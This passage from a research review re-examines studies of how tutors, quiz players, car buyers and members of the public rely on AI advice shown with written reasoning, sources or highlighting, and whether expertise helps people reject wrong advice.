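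Two other studies from 2026 had no condition in which doctors saw the AI's answer without its reasoning. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, by Chu, Chen and colleagues, tested four ways of displaying an AI's reasoning with 22 general practitioners, who were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable AI and 95.5% with an unreliable one. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but accuracy was so high that there was little room for one. The study also didn't compare groups with different expertise. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* compares three junior with three senior radiologists on 500 brain-scan reports. The radiologists worked first without AI and then with the AI's diagnosis and reasoning together, so any difference between the groups could come from the diagnosis alone.

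## Findings from people shown written AI reasoning

Most doctors in these studies saw arrows, boxes or heatmaps, which show where to look but don't give an argument. A language model can state its reasons in sentences, which a reader can check for mistakes. Researchers who have tested whether people do this have mostly recruited members of the public. The tutoring study by Chen and colleagues is one of the few that compared a trained group with an untrained one.

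### Tutors who were no better than non-tutors

Chen and colleagues gave all 95 participants the same short training on effective praise, which credits a student's effort rather than their ability. Each participant then judged five sets of 20 tutor responses: one without AI, one with GPT-4's verdict alone, and three with the verdict plus written reasoning, highlighting or both. The verdicts in each set were right on 16 of the 20 responses, including the first five, so that early mistakes wouldn't put people off the AI.

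The paper concludes that novices did well because they trusted advice that was usually right, while experienced tutors did worse because they often overrode it. It calls this a paradox of expertise. But without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors. They were right on 69.6% of responses and the non-tutors on 71.4%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45).

The table shows the paper's over-reliance rates, which are error rates on the items the AI got wrong, and how much they exceed each group's error rate without AI.

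| | Tutors: error rate | Tutors: excess | Non-tutors: error rate | Non-tutors: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | | 53.6% | |
| AI's answer only | 66.0% | 14.4 points | 75.5% | 21.9 points |
| Answer with reasoning | 75.0% | 23.4 points | 79.7% | 26.1 points |
| Answer with highlighting | 65.4% | 13.8 points | 79.2% | 25.6 points |
| Answer with both | 71.8% | 20.2 points | 83.9% | 30.3 points |

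Averaged over the four AI conditions, tutors were wrong on 70% of these items and non-tutors on 80%. About three-quarters of the tutors' apparent over-reliance and two-thirds of the non-tutors' are therefore mistakes they would have made anyway. (The paper's own overall averages, 66% and 74%, include the round without AI, when there was no advice to rely on.)

The gap between the groups shrinks much less, from 10 points to 8, because both made almost the same number of mistakes unaided. There is a similar gap on the items the AI got right, where its help lowered the tutors' average error rate from 25.1% to 18.1% and the non-tutors' from 22.3% to 10.8%, a drop 4.5 points larger for the non-tutors. Based on the published standard deviations, each gap is roughly a little under twice its standard error. Non-tutors probably followed more of the advice, both good and bad.

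Non-tutors don't seem to have judged the AI's advice any better or worse than tutors did. Dividing each change by the number of answers that could have changed suggests that tutors corrected 28% of their mistakes when the AI was right and gave up 37% of their right answers when it was wrong. Non-tutors corrected 52% and gave up 56%. These are only group estimates, but they give no sign that either group could tell right advice from wrong.

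### What remains of the paradox

Tutors and non-tutors were equally accurate without help, but non-tutors followed the AI more readily, and the AI was accurate enough for this to benefit them. On average, AI help raised non-tutors' accuracy by 4.1 points and tutors' by 2.0, but this difference was not significant.

The result would have reversed if the AI had been right on fewer than about 64% of items, assuming both groups responded to right and wrong advice as they did here. The tutors would then have fared better from its help than the non-tutors. With an AI that was right half the time, both groups would have become less accurate, the non-tutors by about seven points and the tutors by five or six.

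The tutors' caution may also have a cause other than their training. They were 22 years old on average, while the non-tutors averaged 39 and came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Either difference could affect how people respond to AI advice.

The groups were most alike when they saw written reasoning without highlighting. In that condition, wrong advice raised errors by 23 points for tutors and 26 for non-tutors, and right advice lowered them by 9.5 and 10.8 points. The tutors' distinctive reluctance to follow the AI's advice was clearest when they saw only its verdict or its highlighting.

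Across both groups, adding reasoning raised the error rate by about six percentage points on items the AI got wrong and lowered it by about three on items the AI got right (both *p* = 0.004). Most of this effect looks like persuasion. With reasoning, the share of wrong verdicts that tutors rejected fell from 34% to 27%, and the share of right verdicts they rejected fell from 20% to 16%, a drop of just over a fifth in each case. Non-tutors changed in the same direction but by less, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

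People spent time on the written reasoning. Tutors took about 10 seconds per item with reasoning and 6 seconds with the verdict alone, while non-tutors took about 12 seconds and 7 seconds. The extra time didn't significantly improve accuracy for either group.

### Splitting the advice into parts

If a single block of reasoning mostly persuades people, showing how the AI used different kinds of evidence might give them more to question. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw photographs, specifications and asking prices for 16 cars, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1's advice was on the screen from the start and was right 75% of the time.

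All participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. Within each half, some participants saw a written explanation for every verdict and others saw no explanations. The last column of the table shows the expected accuracy of someone who followed the same share of advice at random.

| Advice shown | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Accuracy | Expected at random |
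|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 57% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 60% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 59% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 62% |

Accuracy was 5.1 points higher with the fullest display than with the barest. People would have gained 4.6 of those points by following more advice at random, because the AI was usually right. People in every condition did three to five points better than chance, so they had some ability to judge the prices or the advice. Neither addition to the display clearly improved that ability.

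Explanations raised accuracy with or without the separate verdicts, and their average effect was significant in a preregistered one-sided test (*p* = 0.025). They increased the share of right advice that people followed by 4.7 points and the share of wrong advice by 2.3 points. If both shares had risen by 4.7 points, accuracy would still have risen by 2.4 points, compared with the observed 2.9.

Splitting the advice made people more willing to follow it, and this time they were measurably worse at rejecting wrong advice. They followed 74.7% of right advice, up from 69.8%, and overrode 35.8% of wrong advice, down from 41.9%. Both changes were significant, but the 2.2-point rise in overall accuracy was not.

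Showing people the separate verdicts made almost no difference when the verdicts conflicted, although the researchers had expected it to help most then, since a conflict might warn people to look again. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%.

Agreement between the AI's parts didn't predict whether its advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time either way. All the verdicts also came from one model, so a shared error could produce the same wrong answer twice. Participants seem to have treated one verdict as a second opinion on the other. Nobody told them which advice was right, so the study can't show whether they would have learned to heed conflicts that did predict errors.

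The study excluded professional car dealers and appraisers. Participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice (*p* = 0.025), perhaps only because they were better at judging prices. The statistical model included car knowledge only as a control, so it doesn't test whether explanations affected knowledgeable participants differently.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared written explanations with links to sources. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight yes/no or either/or factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question appeared with an answer from an AI called "Theta". Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation,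 one with three clickable sources and one with both.

| | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The choice of questions can explain why people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants had answered correctly, so most people found the wrong answer more plausible. The pilot results suggest that more than half of people would have given the same wrong answers as Theta without any AI. Most of the 78% acceptance of unexplained wrong answers may therefore have nothing to do with Theta.

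The researchers assigned questions to conditions at random, so this problem largely cancels out when comparing conditions. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. The 6.4-point difference is weak evidence of better judgement, because it is only about 1.3 times its standard error and acceptance of wrong answers had less room to rise.

Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, and the difference between these effects was significant (*p* = 0.002). An intervention that only persuaded people, or only made them suspicious, would have moved acceptance of both in the same direction. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one had evidence that didn't depend on the AI.

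Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who check sources may differ in other ways from those who don't, so opening a source may not explain the whole gap.

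Explanations may also reduce people's use of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two evidence documents one click away from an AI's verdict on a factual claim. Their 208 non-expert participants most often named the evidence as the most useful information, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

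RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for this study because participants didn't give their own verdicts. They chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers switched to this task after a small pilot in which participants were asked to judge the claims directly and often read the evidence and ignored the AI.

### An argument that people can check

One experiment provides clear evidence that written reasoning can improve judgement. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's prediction, 72.5% when they also saw an explanation from a language model, and 55.5% when the explanation was written by human experts instead.

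The published figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so copying it every time would have scored 60%. When people saw only its prediction, they followed 62.5% of its correct advice and found the right answer on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. When they also saw the model's explanations, they must have followed more than 87% of its correct advice, and they recovered from its errors more often than in any other condition, though still less than half the time. Because both rates improved, the explanations must have done more than persuade people to agree with the AI.

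The test statistics suggest that each condition had only about 20 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A plausible reason explanations worked here and not for used cars is that a logic question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can check each step against the text. An explanation of why a car's price is reasonable depends on facts about the market that a buyer may not know.

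### Which flaws people notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) deliberately put flaws into written AI reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one example: a picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail that wasn't in the picture or description.

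Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people still reported an error, so only reports above that rate reflect a response to an actual flaw. Reports exceeded that rate by 24 percentage points for missing steps, 54 for contradictions and 51 for invented details.

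Expertise would probably matter most for noticing missing steps, because a reader has to know what should be there. Any close reader can notice that two sentences contradict each other or that a description doesn't match a picture. Park and colleagues did not measure expertise in the subject, so their data can't be used to test this. They did find that missing steps were the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

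People also seem to have judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of people reported an error if the verdict matched the dataset's label, compared with 27% if it didn't. Reports of real flaws rose by a similar amount, from 31% to 48% for missing steps and from 55% to 82% for contradictions. People who saw a verdict they thought wrong were therefore more likely to report errors whether or not there were any, but not clearly better at finding them. Their suspicion is understandable, since reasoning that seems sound but leads to a wrong conclusion must contain an error.

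People who missed a flaw in the AI's reasoning agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who were shown sound reasoning (4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust). Those who reported a flaw gave much lower ratings (3.30 and 1.99). Noticing a flaw may have made people trust the AI less, or people who already disagreed with a verdict may have looked harder for a flaw. Park and colleagues did not ask for anyone's own moral judgement beforehand, so the study can't separate these explanations.

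They also highlight how often people overlooked a flaw and still gave a high rating for agreement or trust. This happened in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, compared with 14.5% of those with a contradiction. The gap arose because people overlooked missing steps twice as often as contradictions. Among those who overlooked the flaw, about the same share gave a high rating in both cases (45% for missing steps and 47% for contradictions).

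Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. Agreement and trust barely changed. The error-reporting percentages are too low to come only from examples with flawed reasoning, so they must include the sound examples. Some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed flaws.

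Contradictions also occur naturally. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the AI's 12 wrong explanations contained one. In one of these, the AI wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

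The difference is clear, but people accepted 73.2% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, so a contradiction in the explanation mostly cancelled its persuasive effect. About seven in ten people still gave the same answer as the AI when they could see numbers that refuted it. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

### Experienced quiz players

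*AI, Take the Wheel* studied skilled quiz players. Its 23 participants had competed for an average of 3.2 years, and some had appeared on national television. They formed nine teams, and each team worked with two AI systems at a time. After agreeing on a first answer, the team saw each system's answer, confidence and written explanation, then gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. The AI systems averaged 59.4%, so these experts had more to gain than to lose from advice, as novices usually do. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%, so the teams and AI together achieved complementarity. This was easier because the organisers had chosen questions that suited the strengths of either people or AI.

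The paper reports that teams under-relied on the AI 3.9% of the time and over-relied on it 1.7% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the tutors' over-reliance of 66% or more, because the percentages are shares of very different sets of cases. The gap therefore doesn't show that experts are almost immune to bad advice.

| Cases included | Number of cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
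| **Under-reliance: team kept a wrong first answer** | | |
| All cases | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team was unsure | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team was confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| One AI agreed with the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| **Over-reliance: team dropped a right first answer** | | |
| All cases | 666 | 1.7% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team's right answer | 62 | 12.9% |

Under the paper's definition, a team can under-rely on AI only when its first answer was wrong and at least one AI had the right one. In 820 of those 998 cases, the team was unsure of its answer or had none, so it had nothing to lose by accepting the AI's answer. Confident teams kept a wrong answer about one time in six. When one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, teams kept the mistake in 20 of 31 cases, wrongly reassured by agreement as people were with the used cars.

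The definition of over-reliance requires the team to have been right and at least one AI to have been wrong, which can't be true of all 666 cases. The two AIs gave the same answer in 421 of them, and that answer differed from the team's right one in at most 62. In at least 359 cases, both AIs agreed with the team, so there was no wrong advice to follow. In the 62 cases where both AIs contradicted a right answer, teams abandoned it eight times. Their RSR in those cases was 87%, which is good but well below the 98% implied by the headline rate.

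The counts are also inconsistent. The cases where a team's first answer was right and those where it was wrong should not overlap, yet they add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions the paper reports. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although a counting error probably doesn't explain the large differences between situations.

Teams seldom said they had relied on the explanations. In 55% of the cases where they changed an answer and had a real choice to make, they followed an answer both AIs gave. They used their own knowledge in 34% and cited an explanation in 4%. Answers both AIs gave were always right in this analysis, largely because the researchers included only cases in which the team or at least one AI had the right answer.

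The experts' choices between explanations suggest that they, too, responded to appearances. *AI, Take the Wheel* measured 57 features of each explanation and checked which predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that teams chose its answer. Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently predicted correctness best, but teams were more likely to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only feature that ranked highly as a predictor of both correctness and teams' choices. These are correlations, and since teams always saw explanations, the study can't show how they would have done with answers alone.

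It also provides little evidence that skill helps people use AI. Teams of middling skill balanced over- and under-reliance best, while one strong team under-relied and one weak team over-relied. The paper says in one place that highly skilled teams were especially likely to be misled when the AI confirmed their mistakes, and in another that highly skilled players were better calibrated. Nine teams are too few to establish either claim.

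### Which studies can compare experts with novices

A study could compare how experts and novices respond to written reasoning if it included groups that differ in skill, had a condition without the reasoning, and recorded participants' first answer to each item.

| Study | First answer recorded | Condition without reasoning | Comparison by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No, but one round without AI | Yes | Tutors and non-tutors, equally accurate unaided |
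| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No | Yes | None, with car knowledge as a control |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes | None |
| Warren and colleagues | No | Yes | None, non-experts only |
| Park and colleagues | No | No | None |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | Yes, one per team | No | Nine teams of experienced players |

None of these studies has all three. They support the conclusion that non-experts usually follow more advice when it comes with written reasoning, but seldom get much better at rejecting bad advice. They don't establish whether people who are more skilled at a task read the reasoning more critically. Trained tutors were persuaded at least as much as non-tutors, but they weren't more skilled. The quiz players were skilled, but there were no novices for comparison.

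*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways to help members of the public check an AI's output against science articles. It suggests that professional data curators may be less inclined than the public to accept a language model's explanations, and recommends testing this with experts.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closest among recent studies to separating people by what they know. Its participants were not experts, but for each problem they said whether they knew the answer at once, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. On problems they said they could not solve, people did better with the AI's full reasoning, a summary of it, or a list of points for and against its answer than with the answer alone. People performed about as well with the list as with the summary, but they accepted fewer wrong answers with the list.

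Sorting by familiarity brings back the baseline problem, because people who can't solve a problem have few right answers to lose, and the problems they can't solve are probably harder. Comparing the list with the summary is more informative, because neither group could solve the problem at the start and the list still made its readers harder to fool.
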